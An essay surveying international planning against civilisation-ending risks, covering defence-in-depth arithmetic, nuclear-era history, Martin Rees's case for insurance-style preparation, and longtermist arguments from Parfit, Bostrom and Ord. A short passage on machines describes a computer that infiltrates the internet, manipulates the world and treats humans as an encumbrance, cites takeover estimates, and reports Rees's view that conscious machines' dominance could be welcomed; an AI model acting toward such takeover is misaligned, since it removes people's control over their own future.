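# Planning internationally against civilisation-ending risks from advanced technologies

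## What a civilisation-ending event is and how planning for one began

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that does serious damage to human well-being across the whole world. Some of these risks are natural, such as asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions. Others come from human activity, such as nuclear war, the release of an engineered disease, and machines that slip out of human control. Most are low-probability, high-impact events, which are unlikely in any given year but would do so much damage that they may still deserve preparation. The risk from asteroids is the easiest to estimate, because astronomers know roughly how many objects cross the Earth's orbit. Martin Rees, a British astronomer and former president of the Royal Society, wrote in *Existential Risks* (2014) that the chance of a globally catastrophic impact within a lifetime is about one in 100,000.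 Nobody has a comparable count for engineered pandemics or all-out nuclear wars, because neither has ever happened.

National governments already prepare for floods, epidemics and power cuts. People disagree about whether governments should also prepare together for events that could wreck civilisation, and about how much independence governments should give up to do so.

### Four outcomes

Talk of "the end of civilisation" tends to run together a regional disaster, a global catastrophe, the collapse of civilisation and human extinction.

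A regional disaster ruins one part of the world and leaves the rest working. Rees gives the example of an asteroid 300 metres across that falls into the Atlantic and sends huge tsunamis over the east coast of the United States and much of Europe. Most of Asia would still have its harvests, hospitals and governments, and could send help.

A global catastrophe does serious harm everywhere or nearly everywhere, but even a very deadly one may not end civilisation. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 3 to 6% of the world's population, yet states, trade and science continued.

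Civilisational collapse is the loss of the institutions, trade and technology that support the present population. The survivors may or may not recover. It has happened to particular societies, such as the western Roman Empire, but never to the whole world at once. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, 2020) describes how a global collapse could lead to extinction. A conventional war escalates into a nuclear one. Some people survive the cold and hunger that follow, but their descendants never rebuild, and a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided kills them all. The paper says it is an open question how likely a collapse is to become permanent.

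Human extinction, the death of every human being, is harder to bring about than it may sound. To cause it, a virus would have to be almost perfectly lethal and incubate long enough for people to carry it around the world before anyone noticed. It would also have to reach submarine crews, people in shelters and isolated peoples.

The term "existential risk" cuts across these categories. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then executive director of a Cambridge research centre on the subject, defined it in an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* as a threat that might wipe out humanity or "permanently and drastically reduce our potential for future flourishing". His definition follows a 2002 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under this definition, a collapse that some people survive is an existential catastrophe if civilisation never recovers,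 but not if the survivors rebuild it, even if most people die.

Distinguishing extinction from collapse matters because the evidence for them is so uneven. The literature review *Extinction of the human species* rates the likelihood of extinction from natural threats as extremely low. For nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage, it concludes that the likely harm strongly justifies prevention, but that it is unclear whether any of them could plausibly kill everyone. Rees similarly concedes that most of the dangers he describes would be setbacks to civilisation that "wouldn't wipe us all out". There can therefore be good reason to guard against collapse even if extinction is nearly impossible. Even if some people would survive a nuclear war, they might not have electricity, medicine or a state.

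### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues approach extinction by asking what has to fail before an event can kill everybody. They find three layers of defence.

- **Prevention** makes it less likely that a catastrophe starts. Laboratory safety rules belong here, and so do systems for deflecting asteroids.
- **Response** makes it less likely that a catastrophe, once started, grows into a global one. For an epidemic this means early detection and a plan that officials can carry out quickly.
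- **Resilience** makes it less likely that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Stored food and self-sufficient refuges are examples.

In everyday use, resilience is the ability to keep essential functions going through a shock and to recover afterwards, and the word can describe a hospital or a power grid as well as a species. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues usually use it more narrowly, to mean only the ability of humanity as a whole to recover.

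A risk causes extinction only if it gets through all three layers, so its probability is a product:

p = c × g × e

Here p is the probability that a given risk causes human extinction within some period, say by 2100. The factor c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe kills everyone or leaves survivors who never recover and eventually die out.

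Suppose, as an invented example, that each factor is one in ten. Then p = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. If better food reserves halve e to one in twenty, then p = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one in two thousand. Halving c or g instead would give the same answer. For real scenarios that could end in irreversible collapse, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite estimates by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong that range from 0.00003% to 5%, so the highest is more than a hundred thousand times the lowest.

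Planners with a budget should compare proportional cuts, not absolute ones. Take a risk with c = 0.1, g = 0.5 and e = 0.02, which again comes to one in a thousand. Cutting c by five percentage points halves the total, while cutting g by the same amount reduces it by only a tenth. A factor close to 1 is also usually a poor target. If a large asteroid strikes, the damage is global almost at once and there is little left to contain, so the money should go to deflection beforehand and food supplies afterwards. Where every layer has a fair chance of working, the cheap improvements in each eventually run out, so a large enough budget does best when planners divide it among all three, which is the "defence in depth" of the title.

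The formula measures only the chance of extinction, which makes it easy to misuse. With one in ten at each layer, the chance of a global catastrophe is c × g, or one in a hundred. Halving c lowers that to one in two hundred, but halving e does not change it, because e applies only once a global catastrophe has happened. Prevention and response protect the people now alive as well as the species, whereas a refuge that saves a few thousand people does almost nothing for the other eight billion. Two planners who accept every number could still spend the money differently if one most wants to avoid extinction and the other a global catastrophe.

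A policy can also change more than one factor. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of travel restrictions in a pandemic, which slow the disease but may also slow the research that would make it survivable. One disaster can remove defences against the next. The deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two airliners on a runway in Tenerife, followed a terrorist attack on another airport. Aircraft diverted by the attack had crowded the airfield, so controllers could no longer keep taxiing planes off the runway.

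An accident of that kind somewhat resembles a cascade, in which the failure of one part of a system causes others to fail. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suspect that growing specialisation and global interdependence may weaken resilience in a similar way. They also warn that closer global coordination, if governments manage it badly, can itself tie countries together in ways that spread failure.

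### From Wells to Cambridge

Readers of nineteenth-century fiction were familiar with the idea of human extinction well before anyone proposed to plan against it. H. G. Wells raised it with a scientific audience in January 1902, in a lecture at the Royal Institution in London that The Spectator (1902) called "striking". In the lecture, *The Discovery of the Future*, Wells argued that people could study the future as systematically as geologists had studied the past. He then listed what might cut that future short: a mass of matter from space, poison from a comet, a "wrecking madness" in human minds, or a new disease that killed 100% of humanity where earlier plagues had killed 10 or 20%. He told his audience that science could not rule out any of these, "and yet one doesn't believe it", because he had faith in human destiny. He expected a world state within a few centuries or a thousand years,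 but he did not propose it as a defence against these dangers, nearly all of which were natural.

Nuclear weapons changed both the danger and the reaction to it. Rees recounts that before the first bomb test in 1945, Hans Bethe and two colleagues calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that there was a large margin of safety. Other scientists on the project worried about what would follow the test. In June 1945, two months before Hiroshima, Franck, Szilard and colleagues (1945) told the US Secretary of War in *The Franck Report* that no technical defence against the bomb was in sight and that protection could come "only from the political organization of the world". They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

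The government did not take their advice to demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited ground first. After Hiroshima, scientists from the project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to inform the public. It is best known for the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close its editors think humanity is to destroying itself. The University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained* reports that the clock was set at seven minutes to midnight in 1947, partly because the artist thought the position looked good. It also gives the 2026 setting as 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. A panel of experts sets the clock by judgement, and it has never been an estimate of probability.

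By 1955 both superpowers had tested thermonuclear weapons. In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, Russell and Einstein (1955) distinguished catastrophe from extinction. If everyone in London, New York and Moscow died, they wrote, the world might recover within a few centuries, but they feared that fallout from many hydrogen bombs might bring "universal death". They said that the best-informed experts thought this possible and that no one could be sure it would not happen. Most later arguments for planning against extreme risks have the same form.

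Their remedy was to abolish war. They thought a ban on nuclear weapons would be a welcome first step, but that both sides would start building bombs again as soon as fighting broke out. Abolishing war would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". One of the eleven signatories, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, qualified this in a note saying that all nations must agree to such limits and that the limits must be in the interests of all.

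The manifesto also called for a conference of scientists. Twenty-two of them met in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, seven from the United States, three from the Soviet Union and the rest from eight other countries. They came as private individuals, which left them free to explore ideas that diplomats could not. The Pugwash organisation's own history, reprinted in the Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, credits the meetings with a useful background role in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The claim is modest, but it comes from an interested party and is hard to test because governments had their own reasons to sign.

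These efforts all began with a single weapon, but in November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced a proposal for a centre to study "extinction-level" risks from human technology in general, from biotechnology to artificial intelligence. The proposal came from the philosopher Huw Price, the scientist Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk dates its founding to that year, although in May 2014 Rees still wrote that they planned to inaugurate its research programme. He wanted the centre to compile a fuller risk register, a list of possible disasters with the estimated likelihood and impact of each, and to work out how societies could withstand the more credible ones.

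### What international planning can mean

International planning is joint action by states to prevent, detect, contain or recover from a disaster. The phrase covers proposals that would require governments to do very different things.

Sharing data is the least demanding way for states to cooperate. A common catalogue of asteroid orbits requires little from each state beyond money, and with a few years' warning governments could evacuate a threatened coast. States can also compare their risk assessments or agree in advance how to share food and medicine in an emergency. Acting alone is a weak alternative, even for the best-placed countries. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions could best withstand nuclear war, pandemics, large eruptions and other global shocks, found nowhere resilient against all of them. Australia did well across the widest range of scenarios, but even it would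 need continued trade and cooperation.

Franck and colleagues outlined two systems of binding limits and inspection for uranium. In the simpler one, resident agents of an international board would watch the mines and keep each country's ore below the amount needed for large-scale bomb production, but countries would have to give up nuclear power. In the other, countries could mine as much as they liked while inspectors accounted for every pound, which would require more trust. Either system would need more than a signed agreement, because no nation could "stake its whole existence" on the promises of others.

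The most far-reaching plans would have states hand over powers altogether. The American *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) backed an international agency that would take charge of the dangerous atomic activities and leave the rest to nations and private researchers. The United States included this idea in its Baruch Plan later that year. Russell and Einstein went further and wanted states to give up war.

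People take four positions on how far states should go. Rees and those who agree with him want joint planning against rare disasters, whether or not these would cause extinction. Longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, treat extinction as fundamentally different from other disasters. Optimists think that the alarm is exaggerated and that excessive caution also harms people, while critics of central planning distrust the authorities who would do the planning. The four groups disagree about whether interconnection makes societies fragile, how large each threat is, how to weigh a tiny or unknown probability, and whether states can plan together at all.

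## Martin Rees's case for planning against rare disasters

Rees wants governments to prepare together for disasters that could wreck or cripple civilisation, and to start before the first one happens. He has made much the same argument since 2003, when he published a book called *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in the United States. He returned to it in lectures, interviews and a later book, *On the Future* (2018), and was still making it in 2026. Many people think he was predicting extinction, largely because of one number in the 2003 book.

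### What the fifty-fifty estimate meant

Rees wrote that "our present civilisation on earth" had no better than a fifty-fifty chance of lasting until the end of the century. Tickell (2003) quoted this estimate in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, a review of Rees's book, but doubted it because he had more faith in human ingenuity once people recognise a problem. The estimate concerns the survival of present civilisation, so someone could accept it and still expect billions of people to be alive in 2100.

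The publishers made the estimate easy to misread. They removed the question mark that Rees had put after the title, and the British edition that Tickell reviewed was subtitled "The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival". More than twenty years later, Yetman (2026) quoted the sentence correctly, but under the headline *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*. Even CSER, the Cambridge centre that Rees helped to found, has a podcast summary on its website that describes him as giving "human beings" a 50% chance of surviving past 2100.

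Rees has corrected this several times. Looking back on the book in a Harvard lecture, *Martin Rees: The world in 2050 and beyond* (2014), he said "I didn't think we'd wipe ourselves out", but did think we would be lucky to avoid devastating setbacks. When an interviewer later asked how he had calculated the number, in Hulme's *X-Risks and Human Destiny* (2017), he said "we can't really calculate it" and put the risk of a very severe setback to civilisation by 2100 at 50% or more. This is a weaker claim than the one in the book, since a civilisation can survive such a setback. In Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, an interview about *On the Future*, he called it "most unlikely" that the species would be wiped out and again said we would be lucky to avoid major setbacks.

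Rees has never ruled out extinction, though. The Critic's *Not necessarily the end of the world* quotes a later book in which he sees "zero grounds for confidence" that civilisation, or even humanity, can survive the worst that future technologies could bring. The headline of Lambert (2022), *Martin Rees: "This could be our last century on Earth"*, quotes him too, and is hard to read as a remark about setbacks. Rees can consistently call extinction possible but most unlikely, but his more dramatic lines have contributed to the misreading. He told the physicist Sean Carroll on a podcast that "extreme" or "catastrophic" would describe his centre's work better than "existential".

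Rees's fifty-fifty estimate is a personal judgement, not based on a model. His argument for planning would be about as strong if the chance of a collapse this century were one in twenty.

### The argument in five premises

Rees does not number his premises, but the same five recur from text to text:

1. The hazards that people create now exceed the natural ones.
2. New technology lets a few people harm everyone, by mistake or on purpose.
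3. Networks of travel, trade, power and communication carry the damage worldwide.
4. A short record of survival proves little about hazards that are new.
5. If a possible loss is large enough, it is worth paying a premium to guard against it, even if it is unlikely.

He concludes that states should plan together against such disasters.

Rees compares the dangers that people create with the risk from asteroids. Large impacts are no more frequent now than they were for the Neanderthals, while human-made dangers are new and probably growing. In the Harvard lecture, he put the annual risk of thermonuclear destruction during the Cold War at about 10,000 times the risk from asteroids. He also said that a globally catastrophic asteroid arrives about every ten million years, so the nuclear risk would be about one in a thousand per year, or a little over 4% across 45 years. Talking to Carroll, he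 guessed that the chance over the whole Cold War was more like one in three, or nearly 1% a year.

Neither figure is based on counted events. Rees's main evidence is a remark by President Kennedy, who reportedly put the odds of war at one stage of the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and one in two. Even if the one-in-three estimate were a hundred times too high, nuclear war would still have been a greater danger than asteroids.

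The most distinctive part of the argument is its claim about small groups. In a 2003 article about the book, Rees imagined millions of people who each had a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, so that one person's mistake could kill everyone. He doubted that the world would ever get that far, just as nobody can build a very high house of cards. Long before then, he thought, a single "fanatic or weirdo" could cause an event on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks. If such attacks kept happening and nobody could prevent them, society might slowly decay, a prospect that worried him at the time at least as much as a single catastrophe.

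A little arithmetic shows why the number of people matters. Suppose that a million people could make a dangerous pathogen, and that each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

or 63% a year. If only a thousand people had the ability, the chance would be 0.1%. Rees expects that millions will have it one day, but this is a forecast. The case he cites most often is a pair of experiments in Wisconsin and the Netherlands, in which researchers found it surprisingly easy to make an influenza virus more transmissible. They were professionals in well-equipped laboratories, so their success is better evidence for what Rees calls bioerror, the accidental release of a dangerous organism, than for bioterror, its deliberate release by a loner. He does not expect bioterror from groups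 with definite political aims, because nobody could predict whom the disease would kill. The person he fears is a fanatic who thinks that the planet has too many people on it.

Rees told Carroll that Jared Diamond's *Collapse* describes several civilisations that fell without taking the rest of the world with them. He thinks air travel, supply chains and telecommunications now connect societies too closely for a collapse to stay local. He also thinks modern societies are more fragile. Medieval towns carried on after the Black Death killed half their people, but he expects order to break down today once patients overwhelm the hospitals. In the Harvard lecture he said this would happen while the fatality rate was still a fraction of one per cent. Covid-19 has since overwhelmed hospitals in several countries without a general breakdown of order, so he probably set that threshold too low.

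Rees's point about the short record is statistically sound. If a hazard has a constant annual probability q, the chance of n years without a disaster is (1 − q)^n. For q = 3.7% and 80 years, this is about 5%, so eighty years without a disaster are barely enough to rule out an annual risk of one in 27. Humans have lived with natural hazards for some 300,000 years, and by the same test their survival rules out any constant risk of extinction from nature above about one in 100,000 per year. But eighty years without a disaster fit an annual risk of one in a million even better than one in 27. Rees likes the maxim that "the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable", which is true, but unfamiliarity doesn't make a disaster probable either, so a short record is not a reason for complacency or alarm.

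The premium comes from a calculation of expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. At Harvard, Rees said that this method justifies spending a billion dollars a year on protection against asteroids. He did not show his working, but a rough calculation shows how the figure could be justified. A one-in-ten-million annual chance of killing all seven billion people then alive comes to 700 expected deaths a year. If a billion dollars a year removed the whole risk, preventing each expected death would cost about 1.4 million dollars, which is cheap by the standards of road safety in rich countries.

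Rees's argument could do without the comparison with nature, because a planner needs to know whether engineered diseases are dangerous enough to be worth the money, regardless of whether volcanoes are worse. The point about the short record answers an objection but adds no independent support. If Rees were wrong about small groups, governments could still start a nuclear war, though planning would then look much like twentieth-century arms control.

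The remaining argument rests on the comparison with an insurance premium and the assumption that at least one of these disasters is not vanishingly unlikely. This supports planning, but the case for international planning also requires damage that crosses borders, which can happen without fragile networks. For example, if soot from burning cities reached the upper atmosphere, air currents would spread it around the world, causing the global cooling and crop loss known as nuclear winter.

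Rees's argument does not depend on giving extinction special weight, although he agrees with the philosopher Derek Parfit that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 90% of people.

The argument also assumes that planning would reduce the risk enough to justify its cost. Rees is often surprisingly pessimistic about this.

### Bombs, germs and failing networks

He is least pessimistic about nuclear weapons, because states can check on one another. In Tucker's *Observer* interview (2019), he pointed out that building a bomb takes large, special-purpose facilities, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can monitor. He thinks the threat of a war with tens of thousands of warheads has been in abeyance since the Cold War ended. But he told Carroll that the risk of a regional nuclear war was probably higher than ever, and he thinks new superpowers could face their own Cuban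 missile crisis later this century.

Biology worries Rees more. In *On the Future*, Rees (2019) told an audience in the House of Lords that biotechnology uses small-scale equipment that also has legitimate purposes, and that some people practise it as a hobby. He held the same view in Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026), where he said his worst nightmare was an engineered pandemic or the breakdown of the global electricity and internet networks. "You can detect if someone is building a nuclear weapon", he said, but a lone person in a laboratory can create a pathogen.

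This ranking reflects how hard each danger is to police more than how much damage it would do. Nuclear war would come first in a ranking of disasters that could happen next week, because arsenals that could kill hundreds of millions of people already exist, while a pathogen that one person could make and that would bring down civilisation is still hypothetical.

Rees has become less worried about machines taking over. In the Harvard lecture he described a computer that might infiltrate the internet, manipulate the rest of the world and treat humans "as an encumbrance", though he added that experts disagreed about whether to take this seriously. More recently, on the podcast Keen On America, he was "very skeptical" of a takeover. He feared dependence on the global networks that control electricity and the internet, which could be dangerous even if machines had no goals of their own. He thought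 society could collapse within two or three days if an attack or a malfunction brought these networks down.

Many people who work on AI would rank the risk of an AI takeover higher than Rees does. Yetman cites Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who said in 2026 that there was more than a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Rees, an astronomer, admitted at Harvard that he was far outside his expertise. Some of his early observations are also out of date, such as his statement in the 2014 paper that computers could not match a three-year-old at telling a dog from a cat.

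He also has an unusual reason for staying calm about machines that replace us. He told Undark that if such machines were conscious, we should welcome the prospect of their dominance, and he returned to the theme in an interview with Faggella, *Martin Rees - If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Someone who thinks humanity should stay in charge whatever the machines are like would rank the danger differently, even with the same forecasts.

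### Rules that nobody can enforce

In the 1970s, when biologists first learned to combine DNA from different organisms, a group of them issued the Asilomar declaration, which called for a moratorium on certain experiments. Researchers observed the moratorium. Rees admires the precedent, although in hindsight he thinks it was perhaps too cautious. He doubts that it would work now, because the research community is far larger, spread over many more countries and under much stronger commercial pressure. He told the House of Lords audience that any rules governments adopt will be no easier to enforce worldwide than drug or tax laws, and that "whatever can be done will be done by someone, somewhere."

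The comparison with drugs is good up to a point. Like drug producers, a rogue biologist could work in a small, hidden place and move to a country with weak policing. But drug laws have to hold back millions of paying customers, whereas very few people want to start a plague. A law that made the materials harder to get might deter a good share of those few, even if it would barely reduce a mass market. Still, rules on biology could work much better than drug laws and be inadequate, because governments can tolerate drug laws that fail every day, but even one failure might be too many with a sufficiently deadly pathogen.

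Closer surveillance would catch more people but reduce privacy and freedom, a conflict Rees admits he cannot resolve. In 2014 he wrote that some risk of bioerror and bioterror would always remain unless societies accepted measures such as "intrusive universal surveillance", which he called unpalatable. In the abstract of a 2020 talk, *Existential Risk*, he predicted that it would become ever harder to offer all citizens privacy, security and freedom at once. In 2026 he told Physics Today that he worried about how to eliminate the risk without such surveillance.

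The conflict is hard to resolve because the dangerous person looks like everyone else with the same training. In a hypothetical case, a million people have the skills to make a pathogen and ten of them intend to use it. A screening system that is right 99% of the time would flag nearly all of the ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people. It would still have nearly a one-in-ten chance of missing at least one of the ten. Investigating everyone flagged would invade the privacy of thousands of biologists. Barring them from laboratories as a precaution would also restrict their liberty and slow the research that produces vaccines.

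Governments would also disagree about how to balance privacy against security. Rees told Carroll that China would probably care less about privacy and more about security than the United States, with Europe somewhere in between. A common rule would have to satisfy all of them, and anyone who wanted to avoid scrutiny could move to the country with the lightest surveillance. Rees offers only one remedy that does not involve surveillance, and it is indirect. He told Hulme that new technology gives disaffected minorities more power to do harm, so governments have a stronger reason to build fairer societies in which fewer people have a legitimate grievance. Fairer societies may well help against organised violence, but it is less clear what they would do about a loner who believes the world is overpopulated, and they would do nothing about accidents.

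If prevention is this unreliable, the stronger part of Rees's case is early warning and response. He gave his best example at Harvard, where he said that whether a pandemic takes hold worldwide may depend on how quickly a poultry farmer in Vietnam can report a strange sickness. Such a reporting system does not require anyone to spy on biologists, and it is useful whether the disease came from a farm, a careless laboratory or a terrorist.

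### Why politicians look away

Rees attributes politicians' neglect of long-term risks to their incentives rather than to unusual foolishness. Politicians answer to their own voters and face another election within a few years, while much of the benefit of preparing for a global disaster would go to people in other countries or not yet born. He told Undark that they respond to the press and to their inboxes, so long-term measures lose priority unless the public insists on them.

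Rees thinks voters are not much better at this. In the editorial *Denial of Catastrophic Risks* (2013), he complained that people in rich countries fret about air crashes and possible carcinogens in food but neglect disasters that have not happened yet. After Covid-19 arrived, he argued in *How easy would it be to snuff out humanity?* (2021) that even rich countries had prepared poorly because politicians and the public both focus on local concerns.

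He therefore wants scientists to work on public opinion as well as on ministers. He gave Carroll two examples of this succeeding. The Pope's 2015 encyclical on climate change, which drew on a scientific conference at the Vatican, helped to ease the way to the Paris agreement that December. And a British minister proposed limits on single-use plastic after millions of viewers had watched David Attenborough's film of an albatross feeding plastic to its chick. But both examples concern harm that was already under way and could be filmed, unlike a pandemic that has not started. Rees himself says that people grow complacent about events with no precedent.

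Rees gives scientific academies a more formal role. In the 1980s the Pontifical Academy of Sciences pressed heads of state to reduce their nuclear arsenals, and he would like international academies to take up today's dangers in the same way. When researchers want to run a risky experiment, he thinks people with no stake in it should check the safety case. He believes scientists can estimate a risk as experts but speak as citizens when they recommend a policy, and that elected politicians should decide. In the University of Bath's *The World in 2050 and Beyond*, he adds that advisers "should be prepared to challenge decision-makers".

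Rees is much vaguer about new international bodies. Yetman reports that the 2003 book called for worldwide regulation of technology. At the end of a passage on climate and biodiversity in the Harvard lecture, Rees said that we need to ask whether nations should give up more sovereignty to organisations like the IAEA and the World Health Organisation. He did not answer the question, or say what powers such a body would have or who would control it.

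The two models he named also have quite different functions. The IAEA inspects declared facilities, but by his own account a rogue biologist does not need a conspicuous facility. The World Health Organisation depends largely on governments to report outbreaks, which suits the case of the poultry farmer better, but a government can choose not to report one.

### How far the insurance analogy goes

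Rees usually sums up his case by comparing planning for rare disasters to buying fire insurance. People insure their houses although most never burn down, and he argues that societies should likewise pay "a substantial premium" against a catastrophe that will probably not happen.

Fire insurance works because insurers can price policies from records of a great many fires. Most fires are also independent, so premiums from households that don't have a fire cover the losses of those that do. After a fire, the insurer is still in business and there are builders to hire with the payout. A global disaster would have no such record and would hit everyone at once. If it were bad enough, there would be no insurer left to pay claims and nothing to buy with the money.

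During the Covid-19 pandemic, Rees himself said that people buy fire insurance because they know other houses have burned down, but that they have no earlier global event to learn from, according to Research Professional News' *Repeated pandemics could 'grind down our civilisation' and lead to 'permanent setback'*. He was explaining why people are complacent, but the lack of precedent also means that nobody knows how much to spend on protection against such events.

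The premium Rees describes mostly pays for prevention. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he spoke of paying it for climate change "to reduce that risk now". This is like buying a smoke alarm, which reduces risk but gives a family nothing back if their house burns down anyway. Stored food is closer to real insurance because it is worth most after a disaster. The insurance analogy therefore fits resilience better than it fits laboratory rules or arms control.

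In the House of Lords lecture, Rees observed that economists who apply a standard discount rate, which gives losses less weight the later they come, in effect ignore whatever happens after 2050. At 5% a year, a loss of a million dollars a century from now is worth about 7,600 dollars today, and at 1% it is worth about 370,000. He rejects the higher kind of rate because he sees no reason to discriminate against people by their date of birth. Much of his case on climate change depends on that ethical view. It matters far less for an engineered pandemic, since he expects the misuse of biotechnology to be a danger within ten or twenty years, and even at 5% a loss in ten years keeps about 60% of its value.

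Without the analogy, his case comes down to a plain rule. A measure is worth its cost if

reduction in probability × size of the loss > cost

Planners should also count the harm that safety measures can do. Rees accepts the physicist Freeman Dyson's warning about "the hidden cost of saying no", meaning the benefits that people lose when they forbid risky research.

Suppose a disaster would destroy 100 trillion dollars, roughly a year of the world's economic output, and a programme would halve the chance of it. The programme is worth up to 500 billion dollars a year if the annual chance of the disaster is one in a hundred, but at most 50 million if it is one in a million. Eighty years without such a disaster are compatible with either probability, so a finance minister who followed the rule could defend either budget.

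## The longtermist case that extinction is in a class of its own

The rule for judging a safety measure requires a figure for the size of the loss, and extinction is the hardest loss to put a figure on. Rees can leave open how bad extinction would be, because a wrecked civilisation is bad enough to justify his premium. Longtermists have to address it, because they think extinction would be so much worse than any disaster with survivors that governments should put preventing it first.

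### Which gap is larger

Longtermists usually start from a comparison that the British philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984 and that Bostrom (2013) quotes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the 99% war was the greater one, but he believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

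If we count only deaths, most people are right, because in a world of eight billion the 99% war kills 7.92 billion people and the total war kills only 80 million more. But Parfit was thinking of the people who would never be born. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. The total war would therefore end human history close to its beginning, whereas the 99% war might only interrupt it.

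This only works if the survivors of the 99% war have a good chance of rebuilding. Let N be the value of the lives of everyone now alive, F the value of everything that would come later, and s the chance that the survivors recover fully. If peace secures the whole future, then:

first gap = 0.99N + (1 − s)F

second gap = 0.01N + sF

When F is vastly larger than N, the second gap is larger than the first only if s is more than about a half. Someone who shares Parfit's values but expects the survivors to fail should therefore find the first gap larger and fear collapse almost as much as extinction.

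Most people seem to answer as Parfit expected. In a study reported in The Psychologist, researchers put versions of the comparison to 1,251 members of the British public. When the lesser catastrophe killed 80% of the population, fewer than a quarter judged the second gap greater. A survey can't show that Parfit was wrong, but a government that wanted to spend heavily on the strength of his reasoning would have to persuade voters who don't share it.

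Philosophers also disagree about whether it is better for later generations to exist. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) compares a world in which later generations follow the present one with a world in which none do. Antinatalists rank the first world as worse, pronatalists rank it as better, and a third camp, with some restrictions, ranks neither above the other. Parfit's reasoning depends on something like the pronatalist view. Bostrom also quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who gives a different reason to want history to continue. Adams sees humanity as a shared project to which people now alive owe some loyalty.

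Extinction would be terrible even if unborn people counted for nothing. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, describes a calculation by the economist Charles Jones that starts from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. Someone who would pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying implicitly values their life at $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of extinction would be worth about $100,000 to them. With no weight on future generations, some versions of Jones's model justify spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing the existential risk from AI, and his baseline version justifies more than 8%.

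Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose book *The Precipice* (2020) is one of the best-known statements of the longtermist case, makes a similar point in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). A 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than the Second World War caused. Longtermist values are necessary only for the further claim that extinction is worse than any disaster with survivors.

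### Bostrom's decision rule

Nick Bostrom turned Parfit's comparison into a rule for action. He defines existential risk to include both extinction and the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. By humanity he means intelligent life from Earth in general, so humans gradually evolving into another species would not count as extinction. A rich and technically advanced world in which machines without consciousness had replaced people would fall under the definition, because nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth.

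To estimate the loss, Bostrom assumes that lives usually have positive value, that this value adds up, and that it doesn't depend on when people live or whether they exist yet. He then supposes that the Earth could support at least a billion people for another billion years. If a life lasts about a century, this comes to

10^9 people × 10^9 years ÷ 100 years per life = 10^16 lives

or ten thousand million million. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^−8, would be worth 10^8 lives in expectation, or a hundred million. Bostrom has much larger estimates for a future in which humanity spreads through space or minds run on computers, but his argument works with the smallest.

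His rule, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for helping humanity as a whole, and accepts that there are other moral aims. He distinguishes it from maximin, the principle of choosing the action with the best worst case. Because some risk of extinction remains whatever anyone does, a follower of maximin would assume that extinction was coming and simply enjoy the time left.

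"OK" is stretched here to include a nuclear war that kills seven billion people, if the survivors eventually rebuild. A planner who followed maxipok strictly would fund a refuge that slightly improved the odds of recovery before funding efforts to prevent a war that humanity would almost certainly recover from. Rees would surely choose to prevent the war. In practice the two priorities often conflict less, because preventing a war also removes whatever chance it had of causing a permanent collapse.

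### Ord's estimates of 2020

Maxipok is of little use without some idea of which threats could end humanity's future. In *The Precipice*, Ord gave his best guesses for the century after its publication. He reviewed four of them in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*.

| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe (2020) | Ord's view of the change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
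| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| AI with goals that conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 | Mixed |

Ord's total for all causes was one in six. The four risks in the table add up to about 13.5%, and other hazards make up the rest. Leigh's lecture presents the one in six as the chance of extinction, but Ord's figure also covers other permanent losses of humanity's potential, so his estimate for extinction alone must be lower.

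Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war a hundred times lower than the risk from AI. He rated it low because he knew of no scientific account of how a war with current arsenals could kill everyone, and no solid one of how it could permanently end civilisation. His estimate doesn't imply that he thought war itself was that unlikely. A planner who wanted to save the people now alive would rank nuclear war much higher.

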